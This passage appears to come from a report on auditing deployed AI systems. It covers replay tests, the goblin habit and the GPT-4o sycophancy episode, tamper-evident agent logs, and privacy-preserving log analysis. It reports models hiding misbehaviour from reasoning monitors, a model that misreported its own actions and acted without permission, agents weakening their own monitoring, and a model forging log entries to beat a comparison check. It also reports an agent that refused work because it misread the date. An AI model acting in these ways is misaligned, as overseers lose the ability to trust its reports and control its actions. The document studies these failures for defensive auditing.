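OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If no task was flagged under both models, McNemar's test gives (73 − 34)² / (73 + 34) ≈ 14.2, well above the usual significance threshold of 3.84, and any overlap would make the statistic larger.

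The replay was easier to recognise as a test than the earlier ChatGPT results would suggest. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Among tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

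The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. To check this, OpenAI could compare the two models on harmful actions that are visible without the reasoning, such as deleting files.

### A public substitute for private logs

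Outside auditors usually cannot obtain a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the anonymised conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how the models would behave. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

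Some forecasts were much further off than the average. Across the five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a company reports 2 failures per 100,000 replies and an auditor using WildChat finds 200, the auditor has good reason to ask for an explanation. A result of 5 would neither confirm nor refute the company's figure.

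WildChat is least useful for testing agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for other behaviours. The conversations are also short. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Companies rarely release a model's full reasoning, which is another problem for auditors. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. But the effect depends on the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one would expect when the grader cannot see whether the model had doubts.

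Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). They offer two explanations: ordinary chats may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with OpenAI's o3 as the grader barely changed the ranking, but the two graders could share a bias.

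The error estimates come from comparisons with OpenAI's private data. An auditor testing another company's model does not know whether WildChat would be equally accurate for that model, especially since its conversations came from ChatGPT users. Other companies could find out by making the same comparison with their own logs and publishing only the size of the errors.

### Why very rare harms escape

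A replay can reveal only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. A sample of one million conversations has a 9.5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI says its experiments cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Across hundreds of millions of messages, a rarer failure could still happen hundreds of times.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of the shop's conversations contain two conflicting return periods. A random sample of 20,000 would include about 200 of them. The shop could instead replay 10,000 conversations with a conflict and 10,000 without. If the new model gives the wrong period in 2% of the conflicting cases and 0.01% of the others, the estimated overall rate is

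0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%,

or 30 per 100,000. The shop would also have about 200 failures from conflicting contexts to study, where the random sample would have given it about four.

This works only if the shop can tell which conversations are risky. Old conversations also cannot show how customers will use abilities the assistant did not have. If the new version can issue refunds, the September logs will contain few attempts to talk the assistant into an improper refund. The shop would have to write such requests itself and test the new version on them before release.

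## Unwanted behaviour followed across model releases

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar since the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI searched ChatGPT's replies for verbal habits, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few of each. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%. The model used the creatures as metaphors, for instance for a fault in a file. OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming at the time. A percentage rise gives little indication of how common the words were, since 175% could mean a rise from 4 to 11 per 100,000 replies or from 400 to 1,100.

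### How OpenAI found the source

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT. A personality is a set of instructions in the system prompt, so the comparison amounts to splitting the logs by one part of the context. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

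If a sample of 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, about 200 would be in the 2,500 Nerdy responses and 100 in the other 97,500. The rate would be 8 per 100 for Nerdy responses and 0.1 per 100 for the others, a 78-fold difference. Without a record of the personality used for each response, an analyst would see only the overall rate of 0.3 per 100.

The split did not prove that the personality was responsible, because people who choose it may talk about fantasy games more often. The training records provided better evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same task with and without the creature words, so users' choice of subject could not explain a difference. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage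 the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, in which some of the model's own outputs became examples for later training and taught it the habit regardless of personality. OpenAI found many creature words in the example data for GPT-5.5, but does not report repeating the training without the reward, which would be a more direct test.

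*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in small open models. The researchers trained models to mention goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested them under other prompts. The habit spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant", but after training under some other prompts it mostly stayed confined to the training prompt. Across 120 models and four behaviours, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one.

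Earlier training also affected how closely the habit was tied to the training prompt. The gap between the goblin rate under that prompt and the average rate under other prompts was 63.5 points in models without earlier goblin training and 4.8 points in models that had already learned the habit under the default prompt. A fault confined to one personality in this release may therefore spread after the next round of training, so a company should also test for it under prompts where it has never appeared. These models learned by imitating examples, so the experiment does not establish what happened in ChatGPT.

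### A patch in the prompt and a change in training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell. In the invented sample, moving the 2,500 Nerdy responses to other personalities would cut the total from 300 to about 103 without changing the weights. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. An analyst who tracked only the total would have recorded a fix in March and a relapse with GPT-5.5, although the cause was still present in GPT-5.5's training.

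OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company instructed its coding agent, Codex, to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless clearly relevant. The instruction changes the model's context but not its weights, so the underlying tendency remains. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the creature references.

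A patch in one application also doesn't fix the behaviour in others. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) lists eight goblin phrases from a single ChatGPT conversation about a presentation. One referred back to "the same file-format goblin", so the earlier replies in the context probably made goblins more likely in later ones.

Even when the instruction is present, it may only reduce the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. A company can check whether a new release still has the underlying fault by running its test cases with and without the instruction. If the failures return when the instruction is removed, it was still preventing them, and if they don't, the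 fault has probably gone.

#### Why outsiders struggled to reproduce it

*Goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of attempts in April 2026 to prompt mentions of goblins with short, single questions. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned one. Ten replies without a goblin are compatible with a rate as high as 26%, and the habit may appear only in longer conversations. The paper took the results as evidence that reinforcement learning was not the cause, but this conclusion turned out to be wrong.

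Counting a word is also a crude way to measure a habit. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and goblins belong in an answer about a fantasy game. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends two measures, the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. The review, which runs to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the change in training worked.

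They also describe how, on 25 September, Xiaomi replaced a model that repeated itself with a corrected version under the same name. A company that logged the name without the time would be unable to tell the two versions apart in its records.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

About seven months before the goblin complaints, OpenAI released a model with a more serious fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch:

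- Tests on fixed prompts, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off.

None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results, and it gave the test results more weight.

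The good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the tests judged the update by the same kind of feedback used to train it. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the A/B test then shows an improvement. A grader that looked specifically for unjustified praise or agreement would have been a more independent check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

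The update combined new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its later account, OpenAI says it believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A company that tests changes only separately can miss their combined effect, so it also needs to test the exact combination it plans to release.

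#### What the rollback fixed

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A rollback can remove a fault before anyone knows which part of an update caused it. But it also discards the update's improvements, and a later update with the same changes could bring the fault back. The shop could roll back only if its provider still offered the old version.

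OpenAI also saw cases where a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did so. Generation records would let a company compare replies with and without memories. But people with many stored memories may use the assistant differently, so a fairer test would replay the same conversations with the memories removed.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would:

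- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds to block a launch, even without precise measurements;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users volunteer to try certain updates early;
- announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the first promise. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports from a Wall Street Journal article that the model had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release even though the model had improved in another respect, laziness.

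The cancellation does not show whether sycophancy has returned. To find out, a company has to measure it the same way on every release. Wu and colleagues cite one such comparison, published by Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 for sycophancy and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. These scores come from automated audits, so they do not measure how often users encounter the behaviour.

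### Quality drops without a new model

Users can also notice a decline when the weights have not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
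| Software began clearing old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build from the one customers had, and an unrelated display change hid the reasoning bug in most command-line sessions.

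Weeks of testing with a narrow set of tests had found nothing wrong. To find the harmful instruction, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. An analyst can use the same ablation on a single reply, but here the outcome is an average score over many tasks.

The reasoning bug would have been visible in a complete generation record, because text present in one turn's context was missing from the next. Token counts might have revealed it too. Each deletion stopped the servers from reusing text they had already processed, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. An engineer could have looked for a drop in cached tokens after an hour's inactivity without reading anyone's conversation.

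#### Linking a complaint to a server

The serving faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were hard to find for different reasons. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. Privacy controls protected users but also made the bugs harder to reproduce, because they limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback.

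*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints that October. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. They also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a change on for some requests) to reduce the number of possible causes.

The investigation into Codex found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make replies switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when Codex summarised a long conversation repeatedly, and a growing share of sessions used summarisation. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the product.

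#### A workaround that hid another bug

One of the Claude faults appeared when engineers removed an old workaround. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. In August 2025, engineers corrected what they thought was the root cause and took the workaround out. This exposed a different bug that made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results.

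### Whether old fixes still matter after an upgrade

Companies tend to add rules after each failure and rarely remove them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested whether such rules still make a difference on a newer model. The study covers six weeks of one person's work with AI coding agents on a private collection of documents and scripts. The author recorded 118 failures, their fixes and whether the same kind of failure came back.

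Failures of the same kind recurred after 39 of the fixes and did not recur after 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, in most cases because fewer than seven days had passed. The recurrence rate could therefore be from 33% to 93%. The most common failure was outdated documentation, with 48 cases, though audits on a single day found 35 of them. Each new automatic check stopped one form of it, but another form appeared within nine days.

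The author then replayed five of the failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each one, the agent worked on a copy of the files from just before the fix and on an identical copy with only that fix added:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
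| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a command that wipes unsaved notes | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules may remain in place after the failures that led to them have stopped. The table supports this only weakly. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Only the test of the reversed decision removed a written rule and gave the agent a chance to make the mistake. Both copies contained a written ban on em-dashes, and no run tried the destructive command, so the block on it was never tested. Even the clearest result, 3 of 3 against 0 of 2, has a one-sided *p*-value of 0.10.

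The study also does not isolate the effect of a newer model, because the original failures happened on other models and partly in other software. The author repeated two of the tests on older models. Together, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used an em-dash in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in 12. If all the models were equally prone to the mistake, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The written rule about time estimates made no difference to Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

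The agent declined the tasks because it read the current date from the computer's clock, while the files came from an earlier date. This made old deadlines seem close, and the agent was following another rule to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. A replay should give the agent the original date as well as the original files.

One author's small sample shows that the method is practical. The 30 main runs took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each. At that price, the 60 clean runs needed to show that a failure rate is below 5% would cost about $7.

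The shop could use the same test on its instruction that current policy overrides stored notes. It should record which model made the instruction necessary. After each upgrade, it should replay the boots conversation and similar cases with and without the instruction. If the new model gives the right period either way, the shop could remove the instruction for a small share of customers first, in case it has been hiding another fault.

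## Keeping the log complete and protected from alteration

If the boots customer takes the shop to court, the shop's log may become evidence, and the shop will have a motive to change it. An outsider who has to rely on the log needs three things from it:

- **Completeness** means that the log contains every relevant event. The log is incomplete if the courier booking of 21 September never reached it.
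- **Integrity** means that nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was written. An engineer who edits "60 days" to "30 days" after the complaint destroys the log's integrity.
- **Authenticity** means that the named system wrote the entry. A reply that an employee typed into the log by hand is not authentic.

### Hash chains and signatures

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and ‖ means joining two texts, the entry's own hash is

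*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ).

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 September: reply promises 60 days | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 21 September: assistant books courier | 7c1e | b29a |
| 3 | 23 September: customer complains | b29a | 04f7 |

If someone changes "60 days" to "30 days" in entry 1, its hash becomes, say, 93d0, which no longer matches the 7c1e in entry 2. A program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. But a person with full access to the database can also recalculate entries 2 and 3. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different hash, such as 5b88, so only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 04f7, can detect the change. Removing entry 3 also leaves a valid chain that ends one entry earlier.

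*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, lets the operator copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. It also numbers the log entries so its checking program can tell a missing entry from an edited one.

Anyone can calculate a hash, so a chain does not show who wrote an entry. To show this, the recorder signs each entry with a private key, and an auditor checks the signature with the matching public key. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed a common format for signed records of agents' messages, tool calls and reasoning. The draft, written for the internet standards body IETF, expired in August. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the entry, so an agent that can use the key can sign a false entry.

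### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

An auditor checking one entry in a hash chain may have to process every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this faster by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software calculates their hashes *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, then *AB* = *H*(*A* ‖ *B*) and *CD* = *H*(*C* ‖ *D*), and finally the root, *H*(*AB* ‖ *CD*), which changes if any entry changes.

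To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the entry, *D* and *AB*. The auditor calculates *C* from the entry, combines it with *D* to get *CD*, and combines that with *AB*. If the result matches the root, the entry is genuine, and the auditor has not seen any other customer's data. The number of hashes in the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

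The auditor still has to know that the root is the original. The shop can send it each night to a timestamping service, which signs the root together with the time. If an engineer edits the 9 September entry two weeks later, the new root will not match the one stamped on the night of 9 September. An edit made before that stamp causes no mismatch, so stamping more often leaves less time for undetected changes.

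A dishonest shop could still have two versions of its log stamped and later produce whichever one suited it. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public, append-only list, usually built as a Merkle tree, in which outsiders can see every root the shop has submitted. They can also request a consistency proof, which shows that today's list contains all of yesterday's list unchanged. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The transparency log has to be outside the shop's control because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log is kept inside the same organisation.

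### Events that never reached the log

These methods protect only what the recorder wrote. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging agents' permissions and actions, claims that an auditor can use its chain and timestamps to verify completeness without trusting the operator. This is true only of entries already in the log when the operator had it timestamped. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines similar techniques, more accurately says it does not aim to guarantee completeness.

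Numbering can reveal replies that were never logged if something other than the recorder assigns the numbers. If the shop's chat system numbers each reply before sending it, a log that jumps from 5519 to 5521 is missing a reply. A recorder that numbers entries as it writes them leaves no gap for a reply it never received.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that sealing a log cannot show that it is complete. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. The agent's log could be identical whether the claim is true or the agent also sent an unapproved email and did not log it. The signatures and hashes would be valid in both cases, so a check that uses only this log must give the same result in both. If it confirms the claim in the first case, it will wrongly confirm it in the second. Refuting the claim takes only one email that definitely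 came from the agent, provided the list of approvals is complete and contains none for that email.

In Zhao's invented example, the agent's log lists three emails with attachments, and its signatures and chain are valid. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. Comparing the two reveals the missing entry but not who sent the email, because a person could have used the same account. NIST's cybersecurity centre warns against sharing accounts in this way. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, because it is hard to establish who did what when an agent acts under an employee's account.

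For the boots case, the shop already has a similar independent source, the courier's list of bookings. If a booking appears only on the courier's list, the shop's log is incomplete. If it appears only in the log, the entry may be false or the booking may have failed.

### A second recorder

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such comparisons work for coding agents. It first examined 16 agent frameworks. In all of them, only the harness, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools, wrote the record. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting that software.

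Researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because the records were false when written and nobody changed them afterwards. Omissions also happen without tampering. Another harness, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

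Careful reading did not reliably reveal alterations either. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the records that the researchers had altered and 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Their remedy is a second recorder outside the harness, which saves all traffic to and from the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. Software then compares the two records. Anything found only in the outside record was left out by the harness, and anything found only in the harness's record was invented or changed. In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no invented or changed passages in 84 unaltered records.

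The comparison has weaknesses that a dishonest operator could exploit. A model that knew the rules tried to insert 100 false passages and succeeded 35 times, always by repeating a genuine sentence. A stricter rule, which counts each genuine passage only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. The outside record can also contain false information if the harness gives it to the model. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed software tests to passes before the model saw the results. The second recorder exposed the change in all 11 relevant runs because it had also saved the code each test program returned to report success or failure.

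| What happens | Signed hash chain | Chain with its latest hash stored outside | Chain compared with a second recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old entry | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone with the signing key rewrites the whole chain | Missed | Detected, for entries covered by the outside hash | Detected, if the second record is intact |
| The recorder writes a false entry at the start | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the second recorder observed the event |
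| An event never reaches the log | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the second recorder observed the event |

If the shop runs both recorders, an outsider still has to trust the shop. The model provider may have a third copy to check against. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched the outside record exactly. Attestation of the model shows which configuration produced a reply, but not whether the shop logged every reply.

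### Who can write, read and delete

The recorder should have its own account and run where the agent has no permissions. Otherwise an agent that makes a mistake, or an attacker who takes control of it, could erase the evidence. Developers have reported AI agents weakening the monitoring of their own activity. Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their recorder, and no connection bypassed the recorder in 84 runs.

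People's access needs similar limits. The shop could divide it as follows:

| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Assistant | No direct access to the log |
| Recorder | Add entries, but not change or delete them |
| Engineer | Read timings, versions and hashes; open a conversation only for an approved investigation |
| Auditor | Receive the entries for named cases, with proofs that they belong to the log |
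| Privacy officer | Order the deletion of personal content, but not edit the chain |
| Storage administrator | Maintain the storage, without the keys to read it |

The log should also record each time someone opens, exports or deletes content. If each entry has its own encryption key, the shop can give an auditor the key to the boots reply without exposing other conversations. *TRUST* (2026) splits control of the keys among several people. If the shop requires any two of three officers to unlock a conversation, a dishonest officer cannot read it alone.

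### Gaps in the audit of agents

How to apply these methods to agents is still partly an open question. In the February 2026 NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to trace an action to the person who authorised it so that nobody can credibly deny responsibility. The proposed project excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, so it would cover an agent that books couriers but not one that only answers questions about returns. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

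Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe NIST's two questions as gaps NIST has identified. Their review of 89 sources supports that description. They compared ten families of security mechanisms against a requirement for tamper-resistant records that lead back to a person. Two families substantially met the requirement, one partly met it and seven did not address it. The reviewers consider the methods strong within one organisation but weak across several. For example, the shop, the courier and the model provider may use different clocks and identifiers, and none has all three logs. The review also cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

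Even a complete set of signed entries can mislead if someone combines them wrongly. For example, the shop could attach a genuine citation of the 30-day policy to the reply that promised 60 days. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by giving each statement a receipt that combines the statement's exact position in the reply, the source passage and its version, and a hash of all the steps up to the answer. After the run, but before anyone compares the answer with the correct one, a program checks these links by fixed rules.

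The researchers tested the receipts by moving statements, sources and steps between otherwise valid records. The program caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps and wrongly rejected 0.31% of valid records. The joint receipt revealed 99% of moved statements, compared with only 18% for a citation stored beside a separate trace.

A statement can have a valid receipt and still be false. In a separate test, a simple rule that checked for words shared by the statement and its source accepted all 16 statements written to mislead it. Hu and colleagues also assume an honest recorder, so their results do not address the false records in *Hearsay*.

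### Deleting content from an unalterable log

The customer may have a legal right to have the note about the foot injury deleted. If the note is part of a chained entry, deleting it breaks the chain. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) therefore advises operators to keep unnecessary personal content out of permanent entries. The shop can do this in four steps:

1. Encrypt the text with its own key and store it outside the chain.
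2. Draw a long random number *r* and calculate a commitment, *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ text). Encrypt *r* with the same key and store it with the text.
3. Put only *c* in the chain. To prove later what the text was, reveal the text and *r*, so that an auditor can recalculate *c*.
4. When the text has to go, destroy every copy of the key and add an entry that records the deletion.

The chain remains valid because *c* has not changed. Without *r*, nobody can test guesses such as "foot injury" against the commitment. *aiAuthZ* similarly erases the encrypted content, keeps the entry and records the erasure in the chain. A shop that destroyed a key the day after a complaint would therefore leave evidence of it.

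The shop should encrypt each part of memory entry 418 with its own key, so that it can delete the name and the injury but keep the words "60 days". If all three shared a key, deleting the injury would also prevent anyone from rerunning the original context.

Destroying a key does not affect readable copies elsewhere, such as an auditor's export, the second recorder's files or the provider's records. A surviving backup of the key can also still unlock the text. If any two of three key shares can unlock it, the shop has to destroy at least two of them.

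It is also unclear whether this counts as deletion. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* describes guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The guidelines are about blockchains but cover the same techniques. Under them, destroying a key makes the text unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption, and even a hash made with a secret key or random number is personal data. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final version for not explaining further when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous.

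#### What the remaining entries reveal

After the deletion, the chain still shows that one customer received a reply on 9 September, had a courier booked on 21 September and complained two days later. Someone with the courier's records could identify the customer from the time of the booking alone. An entry for a tool named "renew prescription" discloses something about a person's health even after all the text has been deleted. The size of an encrypted file also shows roughly how long the conversation was.

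The shop can reduce these risks by using a random customer number, encrypting the list that links numbers to names, and padding files to standard sizes. It could also encrypt the tool names and round the times to the nearest day. But an auditor would find a missing booking by matching the log with the courier's list, and rounded times would make that harder.

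## Analysing logs without exposing the people in them

The shop can restrict who opens the boots conversation. But to measure how often the assistant makes the same mistake, it has to search thousands of other customers' conversations, most of which contain no error. Almost every part of a generation record can reveal something about a person:

- Prompts contain the names, addresses and order numbers that customers type.
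- Retrieved documents may describe someone who has never used the assistant, such as a supplier's employee.
- Memory entries bring old details into new records, as the boots record includes a foot injury that the customer did not mention in September.
- Reasoning traces may contain guesses that appear nowhere else, for example that a customer who asks for wide shoes has diabetes.
- Embeddings look like meaningless numbers, but a model trained for the purpose can recover much of a short text from them.

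Ordinary facts, when combined, can also identify someone. Many customers have a foot injury and many live in a particular village, but perhaps only one customer fits both descriptions and bought boots in July.

### Redaction and keyed hashing

Redaction software looks for patterns, such as the format of an email address, and for words that a model recognises as names. It often misses people the text describes without naming. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a developer identifiable from a city and the date of a post about a start-up. Redaction can also remove too much. A rule that masks all numbers to hide order numbers would also mask "60 days".

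Language models can recognise more kinds of identifying detail, but they don't remove them reliably. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) asked small models to summarise 100 invented medical conversations and leave out identifying information. The Claude model's summaries still included the person's age in 22% of cases, gender in 53% and disease in 49%. The instructions mentioned names and locations but not age or gender, so the model may have followed them too literally.

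Suppose the shop wants to count the customers who received a wrong return period without storing their names or phone numbers. If it replaced each phone number with a plain hash, someone could quickly recover the numbers by hashing every possible one and comparing the results. There are 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can calculate billions of SHA-256 hashes per second. Dates of birth are even easier to recover, since a century contains only about 36,500 days.

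A keyed hash, such as HMAC, prevents this as long as the analysts don't have the secret key. The same customer always gets the same code, so analysts can still count affected customers. However, if one code appears in 400 conversations about wholesale orders, staff may recognise the buyer. Using a different key for each dataset prevents people from linking the datasets, but the shop then can't tell whether the same customer appears in more than one.

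### Clio

An analyst who wants to know what customers ask about does not need to read individual conversations. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, uses language models to read them and shows analysts descriptions of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Facet extraction.** A model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private information. Each answer is called a facet.
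2. **Clustering.** Software converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones with *k*-means. This method assigns each answer to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats.
3. **Minimum size.** The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Without the limit on accounts, one very active customer could fill a cluster alone.
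4. **Summary.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
5. **Privacy check.** A model reads the descriptions, and the system removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

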